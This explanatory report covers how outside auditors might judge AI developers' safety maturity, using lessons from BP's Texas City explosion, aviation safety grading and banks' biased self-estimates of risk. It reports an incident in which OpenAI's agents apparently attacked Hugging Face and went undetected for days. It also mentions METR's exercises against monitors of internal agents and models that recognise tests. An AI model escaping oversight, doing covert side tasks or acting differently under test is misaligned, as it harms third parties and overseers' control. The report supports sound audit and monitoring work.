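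An outsider's own tests may not be very accurate either. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results get less reliable as evaluators move from testing a single model to groups of agents that work together. An auditor with poor tests could miss a danger that the developer's staff would have found. A written assessment also commits the developer to specific claims, which auditors can try to disprove and can revisit after an incident.

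Both replies are good, but they apply to different parts of an audit. Developers' knowledge gives auditors a reason to collect facts from them and check the important ones. It is a weaker reason to let developers decide what to look for or what the facts mean, because their stake in the result can do the most damage there.

### Who pays the auditor, and who provides access?

Auditors have an interest in staying on good terms with developers, who can hire a different auditor next year or refuse access. METR takes no payment but depends on companies for access to their models, and it admitted that its need for good relations with them affected the Frontier Risk Report. It offered companies the silent exit partly for this reason, and it challenged their redactions only when it thought the matter fairly important. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend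 and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

Accenture has a more direct financial interest. Anthropic is paying it for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. These nonprofits wouldn't depend on Anthropic for income, but they would still lose their access if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

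AVERI proposes that auditors' pay never depend on the result, that auditors disclose their ties to the developer, and that people who move between a developer and an audit firm wait before working on audits of that developer. It also proposes that lead auditors own no shares in the developer. This rule excludes many people who understand the technology, because they received shares when they worked at a developer. AVERI would let former employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no shares.

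It would be harder to limit how much an audit firm earns from one client. In other fields, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would earn about 17% of its fees from each. It would need other clients, or AI auditors would need a higher limit.

Someone other than the developer could also pay. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want an accurate audit. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care about damage beyond that. A regulator could pay from a common fund, or the industry could pay through a levy. AVERI does not yet recommend any of these for audits in general, because there is little evidence about how well they work. It would, however, require outside payment at AAL-3, and it called for progress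 on alternatives by the end of 2026. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was still asking in October who would pay evaluators, according to the CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

Changing who pays for an audit does not help if the developer refuses the auditor access. AVERI thinks auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a company with something to hide does better by refusing. Shlegeris warns that the auditor's grade may then be wrong. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, once gave Google a poor grade for security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. An auditor could avoid part of this problem by reporting the refusal and its effect on the level of assurance separately from their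 best estimate of the risk.

There are also few people who can do this work. In January, AVERI estimated that nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of advanced AI. When METR's team joined Anthropic, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Security companies could gain from demand for larger audits, but his claim is hard to dispute if the six have to cover everything Anthropic does. They could still audit one or two subjects thoroughly.

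AVERI suggests training academic researchers as auditors and creating an oversight body like the PCAOB, which could accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The body could check an audit by giving a second team the same access and comparing the two teams' conclusions. For now, the second team would have to come from the same small group of experts, many of whom know each other and hope to work with the same developers.

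## How can maturity be observed when the risk itself is hard to measure?

Auditors can watch how a developer handles small problems, such as a missed alert or a test result that nobody passed on, because these happen often enough to study. Disasters are too rare for that, and if a developer has never caused one, an auditor can seldom tell from its record alone whether it is careful or merely lucky.

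### Why a clean record proves little

Auditors can apply their sampling formula to disasters that have not happened. If an event has not occurred in n comparable trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the event would have had more than a 95% chance of occurring at least once. After 100 trials without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as 3% per trial. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 trials without a disaster.

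If each major release counts as a trial, a developer that releases a model every 110 days would need about 90,000 years to collect enough trials. Counting smaller trials does not help, because the acceptable chance of catastrophe per trial shrinks as the number of trials grows. Suppose a developer accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000, so an auditor who counts years needs 3,000 of them. If the developer's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day and the auditor counts tasks instead, the acceptable chance per task is only 1 in 365 billion, and collecting enough tasks still takes 3,000 years.

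Trials are comparable only if the event is equally likely in each, and at an AI developer that likelihood keeps changing. A new model can do things the last one couldn't, staff give agents access to more systems, and users learn new ways around the filters. A year of safe work by an old model is therefore weak evidence that a more capable one will be safe.

Buck Shlegeris separates whether a developer handles its current risks adequately from whether it is on track to handle later ones. He expects current risks to remain inconsequential until shortly before they become severe, so an unprepared developer could look fine until then. Signs of maturity are relevant to the second question. But he points out that answering it requires assessors to make more contentious assumptions about what the later dangers will be.

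Auditors learn most from what careful and careless developers do differently. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 0.1% chance of a disaster each year, and half are careless, with a 5% chance. An auditor examines one that has gone three years without a disaster. Careful developers manage this 99.7% of the time and careless ones 86% of the time, so the chance that this developer is careful rises only from 50% to 54%. The auditor then plants three harmless faults in its systems. If careful developers catch 90% of such faults and careless ones 40%, and this developer catches all three, the chance that it is careful rises to 93%.

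These figures are invented, and the last one is based on the assumption that developers who catch planted faults also avoid disasters. An auditor who observes the wrong thing can collect a lot of evidence and still be misled.

### The injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Staff were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower without letting any out, while a gauge wrongly showed the level falling. In July 2004, the refinery's managers had told a senior BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever", according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

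The injury rate is the number of recorded injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Most workplace injuries come from simple accidents, such as falls, that hurt one person. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which engineers call process safety, depends on other work, such as inspecting pipes and repairing alarms. BP also counted a death as one injury, the same as a broken wrist, so the rate could look good in 2004 even though three people died at the refinery that year.

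Meanwhile, process safety was getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 a year. By August 2004, Texas City accounted for more than 90% of that year's process safety losses across BP's refineries.

The refinery's safety plan, dated March 15, 2005, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". More senior executives had considered intervening, but held back because the injury rate had improved. The federal safety regulator also concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates.

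BP then appointed a panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to review all five of its American refineries. Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, found serious weaknesses at every one. They noted that other companies also used injury rates to judge process safety. BP made the problem harder to see by combining its figures as they moved up the company, so senior managers could no longer tell from the reports how each refinery was doing. The panel also warned that a long period without an accident can make a company complacent.

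An AI developer could make BP's mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives false or offensive answers. That rate matters to users and is easy to measure. But it could fall every year while AI agents inside the company gained access to more systems and nobody practised stopping them.

Investigators picked out BP's worsening figures after the explosion, and other refineries may have had equally bad figures without an explosion. Still, BP's managers had better evidence about process safety than the injury rate, and they gave that evidence less weight.

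### Forecasts, near misses and drills

A developer's risk assessment is a forecast, and auditors can check how well the developer's staff make shorter-term forecasts. Before a test, the evaluation team writes down how likely it thinks each result is. Afterwards, the auditor scores these forecasts, commonly with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

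Suppose a team gives its new model a 10% chance of passing each of ten tests of dangerous skills, and the model passes four. The team's score is (4 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1²) / 10, or 0.33. Answering 50% every time would have given a better score of 0.25. Ten tests of one model are too few to judge a team, because a single surprise about the model can affect them all, but a similar result for three models in a row would be worrying. Auditors could not score Anthropic's survey of 16 employees this way, because the answers were not exact probabilities.

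A team can improve its score by forecasting only results it is already sure of, or by looking at early results before forecasting. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the questions and collecting the forecasts before anyone starts the test.

Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an AI agent trying and failing to enter a forbidden system, or a developer almost releasing a model without its filter. A high number of near-miss reports can mean that a developer is dangerous or that its staff report honestly, so the number alone is hard to interpret.

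Aviation inspectors also look at who makes the reports. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG) is a group of aviation regulators from countries including the United States, Brazil and Singapore. Its *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019) advises inspectors to check whether staff report their own mistakes, whether they trust the reporting system, and whether anyone tells them what happened as a result of their reports.

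Texas City shows what auditors can miss if they count only reports. The venting system that failed in 2005 had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three never reached any BP database, staff filed the other five as environmental releases, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records.

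An auditor can compare such records with the reports. Suppose the auditor finds 20 near misses in an AI developer's logs, but staff reported only five of them. That 25% reporting rate is a clear sign of trouble, whatever the total number of reports. The rate is also harder to manipulate than the total, which a developer can raise by reporting trivial events. But a developer could still improve the rate by relabelling serious events as "expected behaviour", so the auditor should decide what counts as a near miss.

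Drills and planted faults let auditors gather evidence before something goes wrong. An auditor might tell the on-call team to stop an agent and time how long it takes, or have a test agent try to open a dummy file it has no permission to read. METR published an exercise of this kind in March 2026, in which it tried to get past the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. It has also begun developing tests of how well monitors catch agents secretly doing a second task.

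A monitor that catches all ten faults planted in a drill could still miss about a quarter of such faults, and it might miss far more of the faults that nobody thought to plant. Developers can make drill results look better by warning the staff on duty or choosing faults that the monitor was built to catch, so the auditor should choose the time and the fault and tell as few people as possible.

### What happens after someone finds a problem

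For each incident, an auditor can record when it began, when someone at the developer noticed, when a person with authority to act found out, and when the developer told those affected. A long delay before anyone noticed suggests weak monitoring. If staff noticed within an hour but took a week to tell an executive, they may have been unsure what to do or afraid to report it.

A developer can make these times look shorter by starting the clock when it confirms an incident instead of when the incident began. Undetected incidents also distort the figures. If a monitor spots five incidents within an hour and misses five others, the developer can truthfully report an average detection time of under an hour, because the average leaves out the missed incidents. With planted faults, the auditor knows when each one began and how many there were.

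Auditors can then check whether anyone fixed the cause. At BP's Texas City refinery, staff had completed 95% of process safety actions in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since BP removed it from its bonus formula in 2003. At the end of 2004, staff had completed only 33% of the actions that followed from incident investigations.

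The manager's explanation also casts some doubt on the earlier 95%. Managers with a bonus at stake may have fixed more problems, or only marked more as fixed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that staff marked safety work as done without doing it. For instance, someone had certified an out-of-date startup procedure as current.

Completion rates also give every action equal weight. A developer that closes nine minor actions and leaves a broken monitor unrepaired still has a 90% completion rate. Auditors can read the oldest open actions first, then test a few of the closed ones. They can also check whether past findings have returned. Baker and colleagues found the same problems in successive audits of BP's refineries, which suggested the company had not dealt with the underlying causes.

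A developer's response to a risk is more convincing when the developer gives something up to make it. If executives delay a launch or restrict a model because of a test result, they show that the result mattered to them. At Texas City, managers allowed the startup even though staff had reported that the tower's level gauge was faulty. Workers there said that dangerous conditions they had reported continued because "the unit cannot come down now".

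A developer could plan a launch for June, announce May, and then present the extra month as caution. It could also blame safety for a delay that its engineers needed anyway. To check, the auditor compares the original schedule with the date of the safety finding and asks what the developer did with the extra time. A developer that never delays a launch may be finding problems early enough to fix them on schedule, in which case there should be records of the changes it made during development.

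### What staff say

People in a company that makes difficult decisions about risk will sometimes disagree. If two years of meeting minutes contain no disagreement, staff may have agreed every time, but more likely nobody spoke up or nobody wrote it down. An auditor can look for objections in emails and draft documents, then find out who answered them and what happened to the people who made them.

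Auditors should look for an objection that changed a decision, or a written answer that addresses the objector's reasons, because a record of dissent is not enough by itself. A month before the explosion at Texas City, the manager responsible for health and safety wrote that the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger happening", but the restart still went ahead without the required safety review. A company can also stage dissent by asking someone to argue the other side in a meeting after the executives have made up their minds.

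Staff accounts show whether a policy matches how people actually work. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 Texas City employees and interviewed 112. Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe. They also felt that investigators were too quick to blame the operator, which gave workers good reason not to report mistakes. Contractors pointed out hazards they said they would not find at other plants nearby.

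The consultants delivered their report in January 2005 and the refinery's leaders accepted its findings, but the explosion happened only two months later. Commissioning an honest survey shows that a company is willing to hear bad news, but it doesn't show that the company will act on it in time.

Managers can coach staff before interviews or choose who attends. Auditors can reduce this problem by picking interviewees at random, including contractors and night staff, and asking them to describe the last time something went wrong, because made-up stories are harder to keep consistent than answers about policy. Staff's fear of speaking openly is harder to overcome. The refinery's own 2005 plan said that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

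### Aviation's four grades

Airlines and other aviation companies use safety management systems to find and control hazards. SM ICG has inspectors grade each part of the system as present, suitable, operating or effective. The five-level maturity scale describes how an organisation manages risk in general, whereas these grades apply to one process at a time and distinguish a process that is in use (operating) from one that gets results (effective).

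The table applies the grades to an AI developer's procedure for stopping agents. Software monitors the agents that work inside the company and alerts an engineer, who can shut them down.

| Grade | What it means in aviation | What an auditor might find at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The organisation's documents describe the process. | A written procedure says what triggers an alert, who receives it and how to stop an agent. |
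| Suitable | The process fits the organisation's size and complexity and the risks of its work. | The monitor covers every system that agents can enter, and enough engineers are on duty at night. |
| Operating | People use the process, and it produces an output. | Alerts arrive every week, and engineers open them within the promised 15 minutes. |
| Effective | The process achieves its purpose and improves safety. | In surprise drills, engineers stop 19 of 20 test agents in time, then repair the gap that let the other one through. |

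SM ICG counts a process as operating only if it is present, and as present only if it is documented. It argues that people follow a documented process more consistently. This requirement is strict for a small laboratory whose engineers monitor their agents carefully but have no written procedure. It makes more sense when the person who knows what to do may be unavailable, such as during a night shift.

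Someone who reads only a published safety framework can usually tell that a process is present, and can perhaps judge roughly whether it is suitable. To find out whether it is operating, auditors need records and interviews. They must also check that the records are complete, because logs may not capture the events that matter. Gomez and colleagues argue that audits of live systems can reveal such gaps.

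A process can also become unsuitable without anyone changing it. Suppose the developer has 200 agents in January and 5,000 in June, with the same two engineers on duty. The procedure is still in force and the engineers still open every alert within 15 minutes, but they now have only a few seconds for each one. SM ICG tells inspectors to reassess suitability when an organisation changes. This would have to happen more often at an AI developer than at most airlines.

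SM ICG's rules for acting on the grades are less suitable for AI. They say a regulator should refuse to approve a new safety management system unless every process is present and suitable. Once the system is running, inspectors issue a formal finding if a process is not operating, but if it is operating and not effective, they may only suggest improvements. Inspectors could therefore only suggest improvements to a monitor that ran all year but missed half the planted faults. This may be acceptable in aviation because separate rules cover aircraft design, maintenance and pilots' licences. Far fewer outside rules apply to AI developers, so an auditor should report an ineffective control against severe harm as a serious failure.

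SM ICG also advises against turning the grades into a score. If a regulator insists on one, SM ICG recommends that "effective" earn disproportionately more than the lower grades and that nobody use the total as a pass mark. It warns that scores can encourage behaviour that damages a company's safety culture. BP's bonuses are a good reason to take the warning seriously, because the refinery's bonus scores went up after the three deaths in 2004.

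### Evidence from 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence of how well OpenAI detected and responded to a serious incident. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and reporting by Fortune, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

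Going by these dates, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own systems nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim had made it public. Its monitoring may well have been present and operating, but it was not effective in this case.

We can't tell why from the dates. If OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, its main weakness was detection. If staff saw the signs and did nothing, the weakness was escalation, and a better monitor might not have helped. An auditor could find out by looking for the first alert in the logs and asking who saw it.

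OpenAI did better at letting outsiders examine the incident. METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on August 26, which was 37 days after OpenAI identified them. That counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted to avoid learning from the attack could have refused access. But it is weaker evidence of openness than reporting an incident that no outsider knew about, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

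An auditor can also grade OpenAI's November rule that a new model must pass a safety review before employees use it. On the aviation scale, publishing the rule makes the review "present". To rate it "operating", the auditor would need a dated review for each model employees have used since then. To rate it "effective", the auditor would look for a model a reviewer held back or restricted, or give the reviewers a test case with a known fault.

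The evidence of Anthropic's maturity comes from its own risk rating, which it raised from "very low" to "low" in August. Few companies want to tell customers that their product has become riskier, so the change suggests that Anthropic's assessment can go against its commercial interest. It is harder to judge whether either rating was accurate, because nobody can score the ratings as forecasts unless Anthropic ties each word to a range of probabilities.

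The reason for the increase matters too. If Anthropic's newer models are more dangerous, both ratings could have been right when it gave them. If it discovered a danger that its older models already had, then "very low" was a mistake, and an auditor would want to know how long the mistake lasted and who found it. In either case, the auditor should ask which safeguards or launch plans changed after the rating did, because it is easy for a company to raise a rating if nothing else has to change.

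Auditors can also examine how Anthropic responded to METR. Anthropic accepted METR's March criticism by listing test recognition among the limitations of its August assessment. Accepting the criticism doesn't fix the problem, so an auditor would check whether Anthropic has since changed its tests and whether reviewers raise the problem again.

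## Have maturity grades and self-assessments matched what happened later?

AI developers' safety frameworks are too recent for studies comparing grades or self-assessments with later outcomes, so the evidence comes from other industries. Organisations with higher maturity grades have often had better software or higher market values, but researchers have rarely checked whether they also had fewer serious failures. The evidence on self-assessments is clearer. Banks tended to understate their risk when reporting more of it would have required them to hold more capital, even after supervisors had approved their methods.

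### Does higher maturity go with better results?

The Capability Maturity Model, the software scale from which many others descend, did well in an early test. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 software products developed by one large IT company. Products made at higher maturity levels had higher quality. They took more effort to develop, but they had fewer defects to fix, which saved more time and effort than the more mature process had added.

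The same researchers reported similar results in a conference paper. But all 30 products came from one company, so the study cannot show whether the scale works as well elsewhere. Software defects are also much easier to study than catastrophes because they are common and appear quickly.

*The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* (Farrell and Gallagher, 2015) examined maturity in risk management rather than software development. It compared companies' maturity scores from 2006 to 2011, on a five-point scale from the Risk and Insurance Management Society (RIMS), a professional body, with their Tobin's Q. Tobin's Q is roughly what investors think a company is worth, divided by the value of its assets in the accounts. If investors value a company at $120 million, counting its debts, and its accounts show $100 million of assets, its Q is 1.2.

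Companies with mature risk management had a Q about 25% higher than the others, after allowing for differences such as size, debt and sales growth. The link was strongest where executives were engaged and staff used risk management in planning and everyday work. These practices are close to the top level of the British scale.

The main weakness is that the companies graded themselves. In a talk on the study, Farrell (2016) listed this as a limitation and added that each grade came from a single person. RIMS collected the grades through an open online tool, and respondents included chief risk officers and heads of internal audit. A risk officer at a thriving company may well grade it generously. The sample also shrank from more than 2,000 assessments to fewer than 300 from listed companies, and then to 225 observations in the final analysis.

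In *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?*, McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2010) avoided the problem of self-grading by using grades that the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had given to 82 listed insurers by April 2008. They compared these grades with the insurers' Tobin's Q for that year. The last column shows how far each group's Q was from the middle group's, after allowing for size, debt, profit and other differences.

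| S&P grade | Insurers | Average Q | Difference from the middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak | 6 | 0.96 | −0.138 |
| 2. Adequate | 45 | 0.93 | −0.094 |
| 3. Adequate with a positive trend | 12 | 0.99 | |
| 4. Strong | 14 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| 5. Excellent | 5 | 0.96 | −0.057 (could be chance) |

Insurers' value rose with their grade up to the third grade, "adequate with a positive trend", but no further. Insurers at that grade had a higher Q than those graded "adequate", by about a tenth of the average insurer's Q. An insurer gets the lowest grade if it lacks reliable ways to control losses from one or more major risks. At the third grade it has strong controls but does not yet weigh its risks together when it makes strategic decisions. Insurers that did weigh them together were worth no more than insurers at the third grade.

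S&P had expected insurers with the top two grades to lose less in very bad times, and 2008 was such a time for financial companies. The result therefore weakens the case for the higher grades. But only 19 insurers had those grades, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Which came first, the maturity or the money?

Good risk management may make a company more valuable, but a rich company can also pay for better risk management. Suppose an AI developer raises $10 billion, then hires fifty risk specialists, and its maturity grade rises the following year. A researcher who compares it with poorer rivals will find that maturity and value go together, although the money came first. Good managers could also improve both, without either affecting the other.

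McShane and colleagues used a single year of grades, so they could not see whether an insurer's value changed after its grade did. Farrell and Gallagher had several years of data and corrected statistically for the kinds of companies that choose to take the assessment. This deals with some of the bias in who took part, but the ratings are still chief risk officers' opinions rather than independent grades.

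Even if better risk management raises a company's value, that increase would be weak evidence of safety. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, even when an accident does far more damage to other people. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $500 million to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would bankrupt it and do $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. The spending would prevent $1 billion of expected damage to other people but save shareholders only $100 million in expected losses, so the company's value should fall by $400 million. A study that measured success by market value would count this as a bad decision.

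Risk managers also do not always aim to reduce risk. McShane and colleagues describe an approach in which a company avoids risks it understands no better than anyone else and takes on more of those it understands well, which can raise its total risk. An insurer might sensibly do this by writing more policies and holding safer investments. An AI developer following the same logic might conclude that, because it understands dangerous models better than its rivals do, it should build more of them.

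### What does internal audit add?

In principle, internal auditors improve risk management by finding what managers have missed. In *From Compliance to Strategic Partnerships*, Nkansa, Barr-Pulliam and Walker (2025) reviewed 77 studies from 2004 to 2024 on internal audit's role in risk management. They conclude that the evidence suggests better internal audit makes risk management more effective, but that how far auditors can go in advising managers is still uncertain.

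Only six of the 77 studies were archival, meaning they analysed existing records. Most of the rest were experiments, surveys, interviews or a mixture. In a typical experiment, researchers might give auditors an invented company and test how changing who they report to affects their judgement. This could show that auditors are more candid when they report to the board, but not whether companies with candid auditors have fewer accidents. Nkansa and colleagues explain that researchers have little access to data on internal auditors' work, such as their budgets and the opinions in their reports.

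Researchers could test whether maturity grades predict outcomes in AI by grading developers and then counting their serious incidents, but this could take years. Suppose six mature developers have one serious incident each a year on average, and six immature ones have two. After one year, the expected counts would be 6 and 12. If maturity made no difference, a split at least that favourable to the mature group would still happen about 12% of the time. After three years, the expected counts would be 18 and 36, and a split at least that favourable would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

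The researcher would also need to know about every incident. If mature developers notice 90% of their incidents and immature ones notice only 45%, developers in both groups will report an average of 5.4 incidents a year. The researcher would then find no benefit from maturity, even though the mature developers had half as many incidents. To avoid this, auditors would have to search the logs for unreported incidents, as they would when checking near misses.

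### German banks and their own estimates

Banks are a better test of self-assessment, because they estimate the same things thousands of times and researchers can check the results. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so most banks prefer to hold less of it. Older rules set the same requirement for all loans in a broad category. From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II let banks base the requirement on their own estimates of each loan's risk. The most important estimate was the probability that the borrower would default within a year.

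Supervisors examined each bank's risk model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to check the model every year against actual defaults. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports that 45 of the 1,603 German banks in its data applied to use this system. These were the largest banks, with about half the loans.

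Supervisors created a natural experiment by moving each bank to the new system gradually, one group of loans at a time over several years. Two banks lending to the same manufacturer might therefore both have estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital.

Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where capital depended on them. At the median of 0.38%, that means an estimate of about 0.27% to 0.30% instead. The lower estimates reduced the capital needed for a loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, the capital they needed for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

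Bad luck or poor modelling seems unlikely to explain the gap. The banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system than on the others, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The underestimates were also largest where banks had most to gain, for example at banks short of capital. And since banks had to begin with models that already performed well, the approved estimates should have been better than the rest.

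Estimates for existing loans barely changed when the loans moved to the new system, so banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered them. The underestimates were worse for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They think the banks used the freedom the rules allowed, and do not allege fraud.

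The result is more worrying for an auditor because there may be no lie to find. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and each modelling choice could have been reasonable. The gap between capital and actual losses was wider at banks that the rules allowed to estimate more of the inputs themselves. An AI developer makes many similar choices when it tests a model, such as how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide and which failures to blame on a faulty question. If it resolves every doubtful case in favour of launching, it can reach a wrong conclusion even though an auditor could not call any one of its choices improper.

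### Fifteen banks, one loan

In the United States, large companies often borrow from a group of banks, and federal regulators collect each bank's estimate of the risk. This lets researchers compare several banks' estimates for the same loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used reports by 15 banks on 14,870 of these shared credits from 2010 to 2013. For each credit, they measured how far a bank's estimate was from the group's median.

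On average, one of the banks put the chance of default 25% below the median, and another put it 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a whole portfolio, estimates from banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the capital needed for a typical loan by about a third.

Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. This suggests that the link doesn't arise simply because more optimistic banks both hold less capital and estimate less risk. The link was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saved more capital. It was weaker for loans to listed companies, about which there is more public information, although an optimistic bank would presumably be optimistic about those companies too.

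Plosser and Santos then compared the reported risk with the interest rates on the loans. At banks with little capital, the reported risk explained less of the interest rate, which suggests that the staff who set the rates knew things that were missing from the risk estimates. The final version of their paper, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), has the same result.

An auditor of an AI developer can look for the same kind of mismatch. Suppose a developer states in its risk report that its model adds little to a programmer's ability to find security flaws, while its sales staff tell customers that the model finds flaws most programmers miss. Both statements might be true if they refer to different tasks, but the auditor should ask the evaluation and sales teams for their evidence.

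The American study compared each bank's estimate only with the others', so it does not show which bank was right. If all 15 had been too optimistic, the median would have been too low and no bank would have stood out. Plosser and Santos also warn that when regulators compare banks, a bank may start to report what it thinks the others will report. AI developers could do the same if they watched each other's risk ratings closely.

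### Trading losses that came more often than promised

Researchers can check a bank's forecast of its trading losses the next day. Every day, a large bank states its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the bank's forecasts are accurate, its losses should exceed the stated figure about 0.63 times a quarter on average. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often this happened in 497 quarterly records from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013.

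| Period | Average times a quarter that losses exceeded the bank's figure |
|---|---|
| What an accurate bank should expect | 0.63 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

Over the whole period, the banks' figures look accurate, even slightly cautious. During the financial crisis, however, losses exceeded those figures almost two and a half times as often as they should have. Markets were very volatile in those years, so some of the excess would probably have occurred even with honest estimates.

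To distinguish unexpected losses from an incentive to understate risk, Begley and colleagues looked at each bank's capital at the start of the quarter. When capital was one standard deviation lower, the bank's losses exceeded its own risk estimate 1.17 more times in the next three months, more than twice the usual number. The comparison allowed for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed reliable estimates.

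These banks faced a penalty for underestimating their risk. Regulators required capital for a trading desk of at least three times its ten-day value at risk, and raised the multiplier if the bank had more than four excess losses in the past year. The multiplier rose in steps for five to nine excess losses and reached 4 at ten.

The penalty was weaker than it looks. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million, so it should hold three times that, or $300 million. If it reports $75 million, it holds $225 million. With normally distributed losses, it would lose more than $75 million on about ten of 250 trading days, and regulators would raise the multiplier from 3 to 4. If the bank kept reporting $75 million, it would then have to hold $300 million, the amount it should have held from the start. The higher multiplier would only take away its saving, though the bank would also face closer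 supervision.

A smaller lie would often go unnoticed. If a bank reported $90 million instead of $100 million, its losses would exceed the reported figure four or five times a year on the same assumption, and it would stay at the lowest multiplier about half the time. An honest bank would still move to a higher multiplier about 11% of the time, so regulators cannot punish every bank with five excess losses as if it had cheated.

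Banks seem to have noticed where the penalty began. Those just above four excess losses had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as those just below. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank's modelling skill is unlikely to drop suddenly at that point, but its incentives change because it has already incurred much of the penalty for being caught. A company can react the same way to a fixed fine for breaking its safety framework, because once it has broken one promise and paid the fine, it may have less reason to keep the next.

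### Where self-assessment worked

Behn and colleagues found that the same German banks' estimates did not have the same downward bias for loans still waiting to enter the new system, where the estimates did not yet affect the banks' capital. Supervisors were involved here too, because a bank had to submit these estimates to get its model approved. Until then, the bank gained more from accurate estimates than from optimistic ones, because supervisors delayed approval if they found that a model performed badly, and the bank had to wait for its lower capital requirement.

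This is good evidence that large organisations can assess their own risks fairly well under supervision. The staff, the data and often the borrowers were the same as in the cases that went badly. It is also evidence that passing an inspection does not guarantee good behaviour later. Once supervisors had approved a model, lenders had little left to gain from accuracy and began to benefit from low estimates.

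Trading desks' estimates of their own risk also held up when markets were calm. From 2002 to 2006, losses exceeded banks' estimates only about a seventh as often as they would have if the estimates had been accurate, so banks were reporting more risk than they turned out to face. They had many chances to understate their risk but mostly didn't. Checking the estimates against the next day's losses probably helped, although almost any estimate would have looked cautious in such quiet markets.

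Outside information also seems to help. The American banks' estimates depended less on their capital when the borrower was a listed company. Behn and colleagues found a weaker bias for the very few German companies rated by an outside agency, and suggest that banks were reluctant to understate a risk when supervisors could compare their estimate with another.

### Which of these conditions do AI developers have?

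The banks' self-assessments were better when someone could soon check them, when a mistake hurt the bank, and when an expert supervisor had information from other sources. These conditions only partly hold for AI developers.

| Condition | Banks | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes to check against | Trading losses arrive daily, and loan defaults within a year. | Test results and attacks on safeguards can be checked within weeks. A low estimate of catastrophic risk may never be. |
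| A cost for being wrong | Trading desks needed more capital after too many excess losses. American regulators had set no penalty for poor loan models. | State laws allow fines for breaking a framework, but probably not for an honest mistake about risk. |
| An expert supervisor | Supervisors could refuse to approve a model. | METR and others have the expertise, but they cannot refuse to approve a release. |
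| Another estimate of the same risk | Several banks rated the same loan. | Reviewers sometimes make their own estimate, usually for one subject. |

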